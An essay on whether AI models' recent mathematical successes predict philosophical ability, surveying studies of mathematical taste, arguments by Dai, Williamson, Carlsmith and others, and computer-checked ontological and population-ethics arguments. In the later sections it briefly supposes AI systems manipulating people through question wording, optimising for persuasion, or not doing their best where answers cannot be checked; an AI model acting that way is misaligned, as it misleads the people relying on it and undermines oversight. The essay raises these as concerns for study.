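Mishra and colleagues tested whether language models and people rate the same mathematics problems as interesting. They had 12 models and 63 crowdworkers with some college mathematics rate how interesting competition problems were, from 0 to 100. The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in the human averages. The average ratings from one half of the human participants accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted people's average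 ratings about as well as other people's ratings did.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the closest matches came from the Mistral family, most of whose models were poor at judging how difficult the problems were. The task therefore can't require much mathematical ability. The reasoning models' interest ratings nearly matched their difficulty ratings, whereas people often found a hard problem dull or an easy one interesting. In a separate survey, 48 contestants at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad disagreed widely about what makes a problem interesting, while most models gave only one or two different answers to each question however often the researchers asked. When the problems were written by AI, even the best model's ratings correlated only weakly with people's (0.34, which could be due to chance). An AI system that chose its own research questions would need to be good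 at judging whether AI-written problems are interesting. The study used no research mathematicians, though, and its models are now old.

In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) had one copy of GPT-5 or GPT-5.3 propose research-level problems in differential geometry and another criticise them until it accepted them. This produced 665 problems. One is whether an exotic sphere, which can be continuously but not smoothly deformed into an ordinary one, can play a certain central role in a larger curved space. Chen and Jiang say that human checking found many of the problems new to experts and worth studying, but they don't say how many. They also call the problems "not so exciting" and say that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture.

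The best recent experiment is in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar 2026). For each of 30 mathematics papers, two Claude Opus 5.5 agents each proposed a new conjecture. One agent chose its own method, and the other had to build a chart of how related theorems extend one another. Three other models then compared the two conjectures. The conjecture from the chart won 50 of the 90 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 11. The models rated the chart conjectures as more significant and insightful but less plausible.

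A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers also compared the conjectures, without knowing which method had produced them, and agreed with the models' majority verdict on 9 of the 12. Two judges with the same overall preferences who chose at random would have agreed on about 6. With only 12 papers and one expert, this is weak evidence that models share experts' taste.

One of the 30 papers is about Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take tokens from two piles, either any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The paper proves that if you relabel finitely many positions as wins or losses, the usual pattern of losing positions eventually returns, shifted by a whole number. Both agents tried to extend this to a family of similar games and found that whole-number shifts didn't work. The agent without a chart went back to the original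 game and proposed a refinement. The agent with the chart treated the failed guess as a clue, as good mathematicians do. It followed references to a 2009 paper in which the shifts were fractions, and conjectured a formula covering every game in the family.

Still, both conjectures extend a theorem that a person had chosen, and the experiment only compared one AI method with another. A comparison with mathematicians' conjectures would be more informative, though mathematicians might not always do well. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) sampled 200 conjectures from recent preprints, and models proposed counterexamples to 70 of them. Other checks by language models upheld 84% of all the proposed proofs and counterexamples, but no experts reviewed them. If even half of the counterexamples are right, more than a sixth of the conjectures were false. Plausibility isn't enough either, since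 some of the conjectures that Erdős and Turán made alongside their famous one were false.

None of these experiments involved asking a model for a new definition. Chen and Jiang rank new concepts as the highest form of mathematical creativity, above new methods and new examples, but they tested only whether a model could write problems.

### Litt's case for uneven ability

In an interview with Epoch AI recorded before the major results of 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, listed signs he was looking for. They included an interesting new definition, a question that showed research taste, and the beginnings of a theory. He hadn't seen any of them.

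Litt thought AI's mathematical ability might stay uneven for a long time. Research mathematics draws on many different skills, and even excellent mathematicians often couldn't have proved each other's theorems. Thousands of people who think differently therefore cover a lot of ground, whereas the few leading models tend to solve the same problems. Litt also doubted that models could become familiar with a new kind of object. When someone invents a new kind of space, a mathematician can play with examples for months and develop a feel for it. A model can look up the paper, but he thought it would need retraining to gain the same familiarity.

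Some of his predictions now look wrong. He expected no AI system to solve a Millennium Prize problem autonomously within ten years, and OpenAI's agents appear to have done so in 2026. His forecasts of the pace of progress therefore deserve less weight, and his view of what models can't do deserves somewhat less too. But he also said that the obstacles to good mathematical research, such as having to be creative and work on something for months, are much the same as those in other jobs. If he is right, AI's success in mathematics is better evidence about philosophy than it would be if mathematics required some special ability.

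Litt also expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to require objects and theories that didn't exist yet. If he was right, Alpöge and Claude must have built some, and AI may already have helped to do what he was waiting for. But the proof might be a very long combination of known techniques, in which case Litt was wrong about what the problem required, and the proof is weaker evidence about whether AI can come up with new concepts. Nobody can say which until people have understood the proof, and even then it will be hard to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude.

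In 2025, Dean and Naibo were more sceptical in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*. They pointed out that computers had mostly settled questions of the form "is there a number with this property?", which a machine can answer by trying one candidate after another. Many famous problems are instead about whether every number has some property, and trying candidates cannot confirm that. The Riemann Hypothesis can be restated in this form, so the 2026 proof overturns their observation.

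They also noted that mathematicians have often solved old problems by borrowing methods from distant subjects or by inventing new abstract theories. AI has clearly borrowed some methods, since the disproof of Erdős's conjecture used number theory to answer a question in geometry. The evidence that AI has invented new theories is weaker, especially as two of OpenAI's August results drew on recent papers that the company hadn't properly cited.

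It was once safe to assume that anyone who solved such problems also had taste. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that the goals of mathematics used to advance together, because people who solved a hard problem usually developed new techniques and trained students along the way. He warns that AI may separate these goals, since companies have strong incentives to optimise for solved problems. Litt makes a similar point about the FrontierMath benchmark. A person who could solve its problems would probably be a successful researcher, because they would have to work out many intermediate results themselves, but a model that has absorbed the literature may already know those results.

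Tao sets aside the question of what AI will be able to do, but he comments on how it writes. AI-written proofs often give too much space to trivial steps and too little to the most novel ones, which suggests that models in mid-2026 were still poor at recognising what was interesting in their own work. He expects the writing to improve a lot. He is more doubtful about the slow process by which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, find the right proof and work it into textbooks, which he thinks is the most valuable stage and the hardest to optimise with AI.

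### Learning taste from the record

People learn mathematical taste, and much of what they learn it from is available to AI. A developer could show a model papers from 1990, ask which of their ideas would be in textbooks by 2020, and reward accurate predictions. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) does something similar on a much smaller scale. It gives a model the text leading up to a theorem, asks for a conjecture, and scores the conjecture partly by comparing it with the theorem. Many conjectures that are very different from the theorem but not clearly bad get only half marks, so the model might be penalised for proposing something better than the theorem.

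The record also reflects fashion. Thurston says that foliations were not exhausted as a subject after his work on them, although the number of people still working on them would have suggested otherwise. A model trained on the thirty years of topology before the geometrization conjecture would probably have given the conjecture a low score. But the conjecture surprised topologists too, so a model that scored it low could still have had taste as good as most experts'.

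Mathematics can correct for fashion because everyone can check whether a new definition allows someone to prove a theorem that had resisted every older method. AI could make this feedback much faster, since thousands of agents could try a definition on open problems and find out within days whether it helps. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest training models to make conjectures using a mixture of signals, including proof attempts, searches for counterexamples and experts' preferences. They warn that rewarding only what can be proved would favour routine results, while rewarding only ambition would favour implausible ones. Getting the balance right may be difficult, but I see no reason in principle why a model couldn't learn a good deal of mathematical taste this way.

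Philosophy also has a record, in citations, reading lists and centuries of commentary, but it mostly shows which ideas philosophers took up. Gettier's cases inspired an enormous literature, and philosophers can disagree about whether that shows the cases were fruitful or led to decades of wasted effort. In mathematics, a proof of a theorem that had long resisted attempts could help settle such a disagreement, but Gettier's cases produced no comparable result. Some philosophical concepts later proved useful in mathematics or science, but a model trained on those would learn mainly about questions that are no longer part of philosophy.

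The closest equivalent in philosophy may be a distinction that both sides of a dispute come to accept, like the one between two senses of "honest" in the argument about approval voting. A developer could look for cases where such a distinction ended a disagreement and reward a model for finding more. That would train one useful part of philosophical taste. On most other questions, a model trained on the record would learn what philosophers find interesting, which would improve the quality of its papers more than the truth of their claims.

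## Arguments from the nature of the two subjects

Some people expect an AI model that is good at mathematics and science to find philosophical truths too, because philosophy draws on much the same abilities. Wei Dai has argued since at least 2019 that philosophy lacks some of the features that make those subjects manageable for both people and machines.

### Thinking without a laboratory

An AI system that designs a drug has to wait for somebody to test it, but one that works on mathematics or philosophy doesn't have to wait for experiments. In Newcomb's problem, for example, you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Philosophers disagree about whether to take both, and no experiment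 would settle it. Bentham's Bulldog therefore expects AI to make progress in philosophy faster than in laboratory science, but grants that this doesn't show AI will be good at philosophy, since a million copies of a model that reasons badly would only reach wrong answers sooner.

Philosophers use some experimental results. *Philosophy or auto-anthropology?* quotes Timothy Williamson's admission that armchair thinking is "far from a 'pure' method", and philosophers of perception often learn from experiments. But a model can read about those experiments, so relying on them only slightly weakens the argument.

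A more serious objection comes from a commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), who thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The commenter said that building a company had cleared up far more confusion than reading and thinking could have. Mathematicians are a counterexample, since they have produced such chains running to thousands of pages, but they can check every step, and a bad step eventually leads to a contradiction or a failed proof. Not needing a laboratory is therefore an advantage only if there is some other way to catch mistakes.

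### From Williamson's view to a prediction about AI

Williamson (2019), in *Armchair Philosophy*, classes philosophy with mathematics as a science that isn't a natural science. By a science he means any systematic and critical inquiry based on evidence, a usage that New Humanist, in a review of his book *Doing Philosophy*, calls unorthodox. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* derives its prediction about AI from two of his claims:

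- The methods of philosophy overlap heavily with those of the other sciences, so AI that can carry out scientific methods should be able to carry out philosophical ones.
- Philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, so many copies of a model could work on parts of a problem at once.

The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, though without much confidence.

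The second claim fits the record in mathematics, where many agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem. But dividing up a problem helps only if the agents can rely on one another's results. An agent can use a lemma that another agent has proved. If one agent concluded that free will is compatible with determinism, however, the others would have to decide whether to believe it before building on it.

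Williamson holds that philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Someone could accept everything Williamson says and still think that success in mathematics alone is weak evidence about philosophy, because the sciences differ from each other a great deal. Mathematics and kidney medicine are both sciences, for example, but the Riemann proof is no reason to expect that AI will soon cure kidney disease. The argument also starts from AI that has automated the sciences in general, whereas the most impressive results so far come from mathematics.

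Two subjects can also share a method but differ in how easily people discover that they have misapplied it. Williamson says that philosophers, like mathematicians working on foundations, use both deduction and abduction, which means accepting the theory that best explains what is already known. Physicists use abduction too, but an experiment may show that they picked the wrong theory. Mathematicians use it mainly when they argue about which axioms to accept, and AI achieved its famous results with the axioms already given. AI has therefore shown the least success in the part of mathematics that most resembles philosophy.

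Replying to the post, Dai asked how philosophy could be just another science when people understand its nature so much less well. Logic and set theory provide a formal account of mathematics. Science has Solomonoff induction, a rule for prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit in its length. Dai calls both accounts very far from perfect, but knows of nothing remotely similar for philosophy. He thinks people's better understanding of mathematics and science lets them formalise both subjects, make faster progress in them and improve AI's ability at them.

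In *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, Williamson (2025) writes that philosophers are usually aware of what they are doing when they philosophise, but that this doesn't make the general nature of the activity obvious to them. He sees no reason to expect a theory of it to come easily. Scientists also made enormous progress before anyone had written down Solomonoff induction, a formal account of inductive reasoning that no computer can fully carry out. So the lack of a formal account doesn't show that philosophy is a different kind of inquiry. The lack still matters in practice, because even if Williamson is right about what philosophy is, developers have nothing like the proof checker Lean for training models in it.

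### Philosophical ability as a by-product

A different argument for prediction appeals to human evolution. In *Philosophical Knowledge and Knowledge of Counterfactuals*, Williamson (2007) writes, "Humans evolved under no pressure to do philosophy." Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and the general intelligence that helped with both also proved useful for philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that training could similarly produce AI that is good at philosophy without anyone aiming for it. Unlike evolution, developers can also aim for it.

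The argument assumes that people have some philosophical ability that needs explaining. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know many things they can't directly verify, such as that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. They also seem to know some less obvious things, including that logical positivism is false. The positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be verified by observation. Critics soon noticed that this principle meets neither condition, so it is meaningless by its own standard. Williamson thinks the deeper fault is that the positivists never managed to say which method of verification gives an ordinary sentence such as "Jo is at home" its meaning.

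These examples make it plausible that people can reach some philosophical truths by thinking, but they are weaker evidence that people can settle the questions that still divide philosophers. People also judge human philosophy by human standards, so they could easily overestimate their ability to do it, which is a by-product of evolution. In ethics, the truth might depend on human attitudes, which would explain why humans have some insight into it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this couldn't explain knowledge about the nature of time or the existence of God, and that facts about human attitudes would be easier for AI to learn because people can verify them.

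Williamson argues that philosophers judge what is possible and what is necessary with the same ability people use every day to work out what would have happened in different circumstances. In his example, someone in the mountains sees a rock slide into a bush and wonders where it would have ended up if the bush had not been there. She pictures it bouncing down the slope and concludes that it would have landed in the lake. She could have pictured it looping the loop, but her sense of how nature works constrains her imagination. Williamson also says that mathematical ability grew out of simpler abilities to perceive, count, reason and discuss.

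If mathematics and philosophy grew out of the same underlying ability in humans, then AI's success in mathematics is evidence that AI has that ability. But AI could have acquired its mathematical ability in another way. Evolution didn't select humans for proving theorems, whereas developers have rewarded models for doing so. A person who can prove deep theorems does it with a brain that evolved for other purposes, so she can probably also do things like judge where a thrown rock will land. It is less clear what else a model must be able to do if its mathematical ability came from practice on mathematics. Today's models have many other abilities, but we can't estimate from the evolutionary argument how much their mathematical ability depends on these.

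Philosophy might also require consciousness in a way that mathematics does not. An AI system that had never felt pain might be unable to see what is bad about it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models trained on human writing already pick up many human intuitions, including that pointless intense pain is bad, and that people could try to build conscious AI if consciousness proved necessary.

### Why a proof can end a debate

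Dai's case against prediction starts from a difference in how debates end in the two subjects. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he calls philosophy in a sense the opposite of mathematics, where a proof can settle any debate, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws. He compares mathematics to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly.

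For example, finding out whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 47, 58, 76 and 89 add up to 150 may mean searching through 128 possible selections, and with sixty numbers there would be more than a billion billion. But anyone given 14, 47 and 89 can check the answer with one sum. Similarly, deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a million lines is a problem in NP, and the proof is the certificate, which is the evidence used to check the answer. A proof that may take 167 years to find can be checked in much less time.

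Some problems need more than a short certificate. To show that White can force checkmate in three moves, one must give a first move and an answer to every reply Black could make. If Black always has 30 legal replies, a complete strategy lists 1 first move, 30 second moves and 900 third moves, or 931 in all. For checkmate in twenty moves, the list would have more than 10²⁸ entries. A philosophical argument is similar because it has to withstand every objection, and each reply to an objection may face further objections.

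A chess game ends, but Dai suggests that no fixed number of rounds of debate may be enough to settle every philosophical question. For example, when Gettier published his cases in 1963, nobody could have said how many more rounds the debate about knowledge would need.

Mathematics settles its debates more reliably than philosophy does, but the difference is not absolute. A mathematical debate ends only if somebody finds a proof, and some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms. Some philosophical debates also end, or nearly do. The objection that the logical positivists' verification principle fails its own test can be stated in two sentences, and few philosophers now defend the principle. A philosopher can sometimes refute a position with one short argument, much as a mathematician can refute a conjecture with one counterexample, but showing that a surviving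 position is true is much harder.

### A machine that may always change its answer

Dai also compares philosophy to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's general Turing machine. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, gives its answer and stops. A general Turing machine can keep editing its answer. It solves a problem if it eventually stops changing its answer and the final answer is correct, even if the machine runs for ever.

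The Riemann Hypothesis, restated as a claim about every whole number, illustrates this. Suppose a machine prints "true", then tests the numbers one by one, ready to change its answer to "false" if one fails. If the hypothesis is true, the machine is right from the start and never changes its answer. But someone who looks after a trillion tests can't tell whether the answer is final. The proof by Alpöge and Claude shows that it is, which the machine's tests never could.

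In Dai's analogy, philosophers keep adjusting their views in response to new arguments and never know when they have reached the right one. AI could run this process much faster and so reach the truth sooner, but people would be no better at recognising it. The analogy may also be too optimistic about philosophy, because it assumes that philosophers would eventually settle on correct answers. They might instead keep changing their minds forever, or settle on false answers.

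If such a machine were the only way to solve some important problems, people would want to take it apart and build copies. Nobody understands philosophical reasoning well enough to do that. Developers could instead train a model to imitate the machine's visible behaviour, but Dai argues that part of what determines that behaviour may be hidden inside the machine, and that without understanding the original, nobody could be sure the copy would end up with the same answers.

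One commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and trusting them if they continued to agree. Dai replied that the models might all fail on whole classes of problems nobody had thought of yet.

### Three parts of philosophical reasoning

To make the difficulty more concrete, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. A philosopher

1. proposes new ideas, arguments and counterarguments,
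2. evaluates the ones already on the table, and
3. updates a hidden state, which changes how she will propose and evaluate in future.

Suppose a philosopher hears a hundred moral arguments that depend on bizarre cases and gradually stops trusting her intuitions about such cases. She now proposes different arguments and thinks less of some she used to like. Her published papers show her conclusions, but probably not the loss of trust that led to them.

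Dai thinks machine learning would struggle to capture how philosophers propose ideas, because there is too little training data, and how they update their hidden state, because nobody can observe it. He thinks a developer might still be able to train a model to evaluate arguments, then search for the arguments it scores highest. He gives this some chance of working well, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts would be safe in the long run.

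Mathematicians have hidden states too, but AI has become very good at proposing proofs anyway. Models didn't need to copy those states, because training with verifiers and answer keys reinforced whichever of the models' own habits worked. This suggests that machine learning can supply Dai's first and third parts when it has a reliable reward, and his 2019 pessimism about them now looks too general. But it also makes his argument depend more on the reward, because without one, developers are back to imitating philosophers, and the hidden state becomes a problem again.

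In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators were then bad at. Good examples of either made up a small share of the training data. But developers could photograph more hands and understood how hands are built, and anyone could easily spot a sixth finger. Philosophy had none of these advantages. Dai later noted that AI had become much better at drawing hands, as one would expect on this account. Mathematics has the same advantages. If they also explain AI's success in mathematics, AI was likely to succeed there whether or not it had philosophical ability, so its success is almost no evidence about philosophy.

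### Choosing methods by their success elsewhere

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, has proposed a three-step way to get a reward for philosophy from other subjects. Bentham's Bulldog calls it arguably the most promising plan for getting AI to reason well about philosophy.

First, developers train several superintelligent systems to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or broad policies for forming beliefs. These might differ in whether they give more weight to intuitions about particular cases or to general principles, and in how much they value simplicity relative to fitting the data. Second, people test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, science and forecasting. Third, they put philosophical questions to the system that did best and trust its answers.

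Under this plan, success in mathematics would directly help predict success in philosophy. The plan assumes that the method that works best on checkable questions also works best on uncheckable ones. It also assumes that the winning system won because of its method, and that it will keep using that method when nobody can check its answers.

The first assumption has some support, because human philosophers already borrow methods this way. Carlsmith suggests that much of philosophy may be an extension of general clear thinking, combined with habits, such as preferring simple theories, that people learned to trust in subjects with more objective answers. But a preference for simplicity that works well in physics might work poorly in ethics. If the moral truth is a messy list of duties, a system that won its forecasting contest by preferring simple theories might assign high confidence to a simple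 moral theory that is wrong.

The plan could also fail if starting intuitions matter more than method. Suppose two systems update perfectly by Bayes' rule. The first starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim that it is always wrong to punish an innocent person, and the second starts with odds of 9 to 1 against it. They consider the same arguments, which together triple the odds in favour of the claim. The first system ends at 27 to 1 in favour and the second at 3 to 1 against. They still disagree, although both applied the same method correctly.

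Starting points matter much less when evidence is plentiful. Ten independent observations that each multiply the odds by 3 would together multiply them by 59,049. Even the second system, which starts at odds of 1 to 9, would end at 6,561 to 1. Both systems could therefore get excellent scores in forecasting and science, and those scores would give no reason to prefer one system's moral intuitions to the other's.

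Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this problem but replies that training might also improve the intuitions. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't. That seems right for errors that also cause mistakes on checkable questions, as neglecting scale does. But training can't correct an intuition in this way if it affects only the system's moral views.

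The blogger also suggests combining the views of several of the best systems. This would remove some individual quirks, but systems trained on the same human writing could share a mistaken intuition, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges.

### Philosophy as the clarification of language

Dai and Williamson both treat philosophy as a search for answers to general questions. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought it should clarify language and expose confusions, and on that view AI may already be close to the best humans at philosophy. Language models are good at criticising and clarifying writing, millions of people use them for this, and developers have strong commercial reasons to improve them. A model could help someone by pointing out that she and her opponent mean different things by "honest", even if the model has no theory of honesty.

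If Wittgenstein was right that philosophical problems arise from confusion about language, then a model's success in mathematics is poor evidence of its ability in philosophy. Its skill with ambiguous words would be better evidence. But a model can write fluently without drawing clear distinctions, as the older model Claude Opus 4 showed with the Aunt Dahlia argument.

Williamson rejects this picture of philosophy. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* illustrates his view by saying that someone who studies knowledge is no more concerned with the word "knowledge" than an ornithologist is with the word "bird". Williamson also notes that Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* counts as senseless by its own standard. A modest version of this picture can avoid both objections by saying that clarification is one useful part of philosophy. But then AI could be excellent at that part and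 still leave many questions open. For example, people who have separated the two senses of "honest" may still disagree about which kind a voting system should encourage.

### Whether ability comes by default, and whether it is enough

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that sufficiently advanced AI will probably become capable of good philosophy by default. He argues that AI that is better than humans at everything will be better at philosophy too. This is true by definition, so it is no reason to expect philosophical ability to arrive soon after mathematical ability. He accepts that the timing may depend on how much developers invest in teaching AI philosophy, and that earlier systems might need specialised data.

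He is concerned with what he calls human-like philosophy, the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He thinks its main use is extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people might be trying to decide whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to this case, but people may still care about extending it in their own way, which they can't fully describe.

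Carlsmith thinks all rational beings are more likely to converge on similar practices in mathematics and science than in ethics. If so, a system could learn to prove theorems without human examples, but it would have to learn human-like ethics from humans, much as a child picks up a culture. This difference would count against predicting success in philosophy from success in mathematics.

He is more worried that AI won't use its ability than that it will lack it. A system might be able to predict exactly how people would extend their idea of honesty to a new case, yet act on a slightly different idea. Asking people wouldn't always solve this. If the system can predict that they will answer A to one wording of a question and B to another, it needs a view about manipulation to choose the wording. A mathematical system with odd goals would still have to produce a proof that passes the check,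 but someone who receives a philosophical answer has no equally reliable way to tell whether the system did its best.

Carlsmith considers this a version of the wider problem of getting AI to do good research when people can't easily test the results. He grants that philosophy may be a harder case than most. People can judge a model's long-range forecasting by grading its short-range forecasts, but philosophers, especially in ethics, never get this kind of feedback. They can see that people have come to agree, but not whether the view they agree on is true.

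Dai replied that the essay understates the difficulties. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and he doubts that people's judgements would remain reliable once a superhuman system was optimising to satisfy them. He has so far found methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors underwhelming. He also argued that AI might look philosophically competent while missing important parts of how people reason. Because philosophers disagree so much, he added, much of human philosophy must be wrong, and developers who want AI to reason as humans do must either choose one tradition for everybody or somehow reproduce them all.

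A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* asked why models wouldn't become competent at philosophy by learning from the philosophical literature and human ratings. The commenter also expected people to notice if they didn't, just as nobody would employ AI as a mathematician if it were bad at mathematics. Dai answered that he was quite uncertain about many of these points, but that developers might optimise AI for persuasion, leaving people unable to defend themselves against bad but convincing philosophical arguments. The comparison with mathematicians also holds only if philosophical mistakes are about as easy to notice as mathematical ones.

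In a comment on the EA Forum's copy of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai worried that progress on the easier problems might give people a false sense of security, since at the time almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy. The mathematical results could have a similar effect if people who trust a model's theorems start trusting its ethics as well. In his reply to Carlsmith, Dai mainly feared that AI would overtake humans in most fields while its philosophy lagged or became distorted, and that it would then be too late to stop. He later thought of one narrow way out, which is for the AI systems themselves to realise they are bad at philosophy and understand why that matters. He expects them to lack this ability by default too, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to teach than philosophy.

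## Philosophical arguments checked by computer

Most of Dai's worries don't apply to philosophical arguments stated as axioms and a derivation. A verifier can check such an argument exactly as it checks a theorem, so AI's skill at proving theorems is directly useful. People were checking philosophical arguments by computer well before language models could write good proofs, and their results show how much a philosopher can learn from a verified argument.

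### Gödel's argument for the existence of God

The logician Kurt Gödel worked on a proof of God's existence for many years, apparently since the 1940s or even earlier, according to *Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*. He wrote one version down in 1970, and the logician Dana Scott presented a slightly different one. Both call a being God-like if it has every positive property. Neither defines "positive", but in Scott's version five axioms restrict what it can mean:

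- For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- Anything that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- Being God-like is positive.
- Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

Suppose nothing could have a certain positive property. That property would then imply every other property, because nothing could have the first and lack the second. It would even imply its own negation, which would therefore be positive too, and the first axiom rules this out. So each positive property could belong to something, and in particular a God-like being is possible. In any possible world that contains such a being, it has necessary existence, because it has every positive property. A God-like being must therefore exist in every world that is possible from that one, including ours.

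Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated this argument into a form that theorem provers could handle, in which "necessarily p" becomes "p is true in every accessible possible world". Two proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL and Coq, verified Scott's version in full. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, repeated the work in Lean and confirmed that the argument needs only one assumption about accessibility, that if one world is accessible from a second, the second is accessible from the first. He also turned the steps of the argument and its variants into 294 small theorems. Six automated provers, none of them language models, proved 232 of these with at most a minute for each attempt.

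The provers also unexpectedly found that Gödel's 1970 axioms contradict each other. The problem comes from his definition of an essence. In Scott's version, an essence of a thing is a property that the thing has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. Gödel's definition left out the requirement that the thing have the property. An impossible property, such as being both red and not red, implies every property, so under Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, something must have that essence. Nothing could then have necessary existence, because something would have to be both red and not red. But the axioms also imply that something could have necessary existence, because it is a positive property.

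Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that the prover Leo-II detected the inconsistency in 2013, about forty years after Gödel's manuscript began to circulate, and that they needed a long time to understand the prover's refutation. *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022) notes that Scott had added the words missing from the manuscript because they seemed natural, without knowing that they removed a contradiction. In the mailing-list thread *Odifreddi* (2022), the mathematician Timothy Chow called the mistake "a minor, fixable bug". The repair is easy, as Chow said, but a computer found an error that decades of interested readers had missed, which is good evidence that machines can be better than people at checking inferences in philosophy.

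Scott's version is consistent, but it implies that whatever is true is necessarily true, which most people find unwelcome. Suppose that it is raining in Vienna. The God-like being then has the property of being such that it is raining in Vienna. Since being God-like is its essence, being God-like necessarily implies this property. A God-like being exists in every possible world, so it is raining in Vienna in every possible world. The same reasoning works for any truth. Logicians call this modal collapse, and *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (2017) adds that it arguably leaves no room for free will.

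The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had already noticed the collapse in 1987, and the provers confirmed it. Some philosophers treat it as a reason to change the axioms, and several have published variants that avoid it. Srećko Kovač has argued that Gödel may have intended it. They can all accept the verified derivation, because it doesn't settle whether the collapse is a flaw or whether the axioms are true. According to the first axiom, for example, either being left-handed or not being left-handed is positive, and a reader may reasonably doubt that either is.

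### Anselm's argument and a mistranslation

In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that the greatest conceivable thing must exist, since otherwise we could conceive of something greater. The philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta published a formal version in 1991. In their logic, "there is" also covers things that don't exist, and the argument has three premises:

1. There is a conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable.
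2. If the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist, then something conceivable is greater than it.
3. Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.

The third premise ensures that at most one thing fits the description in the first, so it makes sense to talk about "the" greatest conceivable thing. In *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011), Oppenheimer and Zalta reported that the automated prover PROVER9 had found a valid proof from the second premise alone.

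The trouble was in the translation, because PROVER9 has no way to write phrases such as "the greatest conceivable thing". These phrases are tricky even for people. Rushby's *Computational Metaphysics* gives the standard example, "The present King of France is bald", which might be true, false or inadmissible. Paweł Garbacz criticised the encoding in 2012, and Oppenheimer and Zalta agree in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017) that it wasn't faithful. They had used one formula to translate both the claim that something is true of the F and the claim that there is such a thing as the F, which made a step too easy to prove. With a better translation, PROVER9 needs all three premises.

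Oppenheimer and Zalta still defend a one-premise argument that PROVER9's output inspired, although it is not the proof PROVER9 found. If the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist, then by the second premise something conceivable is greater than it. But in their logic, nothing can be greater than "the F" unless there is such a thing as the F. So there is a greatest conceivable thing, and nothing conceivable can be greater than it, which is a contradiction.

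This argument is valid, but it probably does not improve Anselm's case. Someone who thinks there is no greatest conceivable thing, just as there is no greatest number, has to reject the second premise as Oppenheimer and Zalta formalise it. The first premise openly stated that there is a greatest conceivable thing, and now the second premise implies it. Mathematicians usually welcome a proof from fewer axioms, but philosophers also have to ask whether the remaining premise has become harder to believe.

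### The repugnant conclusion in numbers

Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people, has arguments that are just as rigorous and whose premises are easier to accept. Consider three populations, measuring welfare on a scale where any life above 0 is worth living:

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
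| A+ | 100 people at 100 and 100 people at 40 | 14,000 | 70 |
| B | 200 people at 75 | 15,000 | 75 |

Three premises make B better than A:

- Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make an outcome worse. So A+ is at least as good as A.
- If two populations are the same size, the one with higher total welfare and perfect equality is better. So B is better than A+.
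- If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is better than the third. This is a form of transitivity.

We can now repeat the step from B by adding 200 people at 30, then comparing the result with 400 people at 56.25. Each round doubles the population and multiplies everyone's welfare by 0.75, so after n rounds there are 100 × 2ⁿ people with welfare 100 × 0.75ⁿ. After 16 rounds there are about 6.6 million people with welfare of about 1, and after 24 rounds nearly 1.7 billion people with welfare of about 0.1. By transitivity, each of these populations is better than the original 100 people with excellent lives. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

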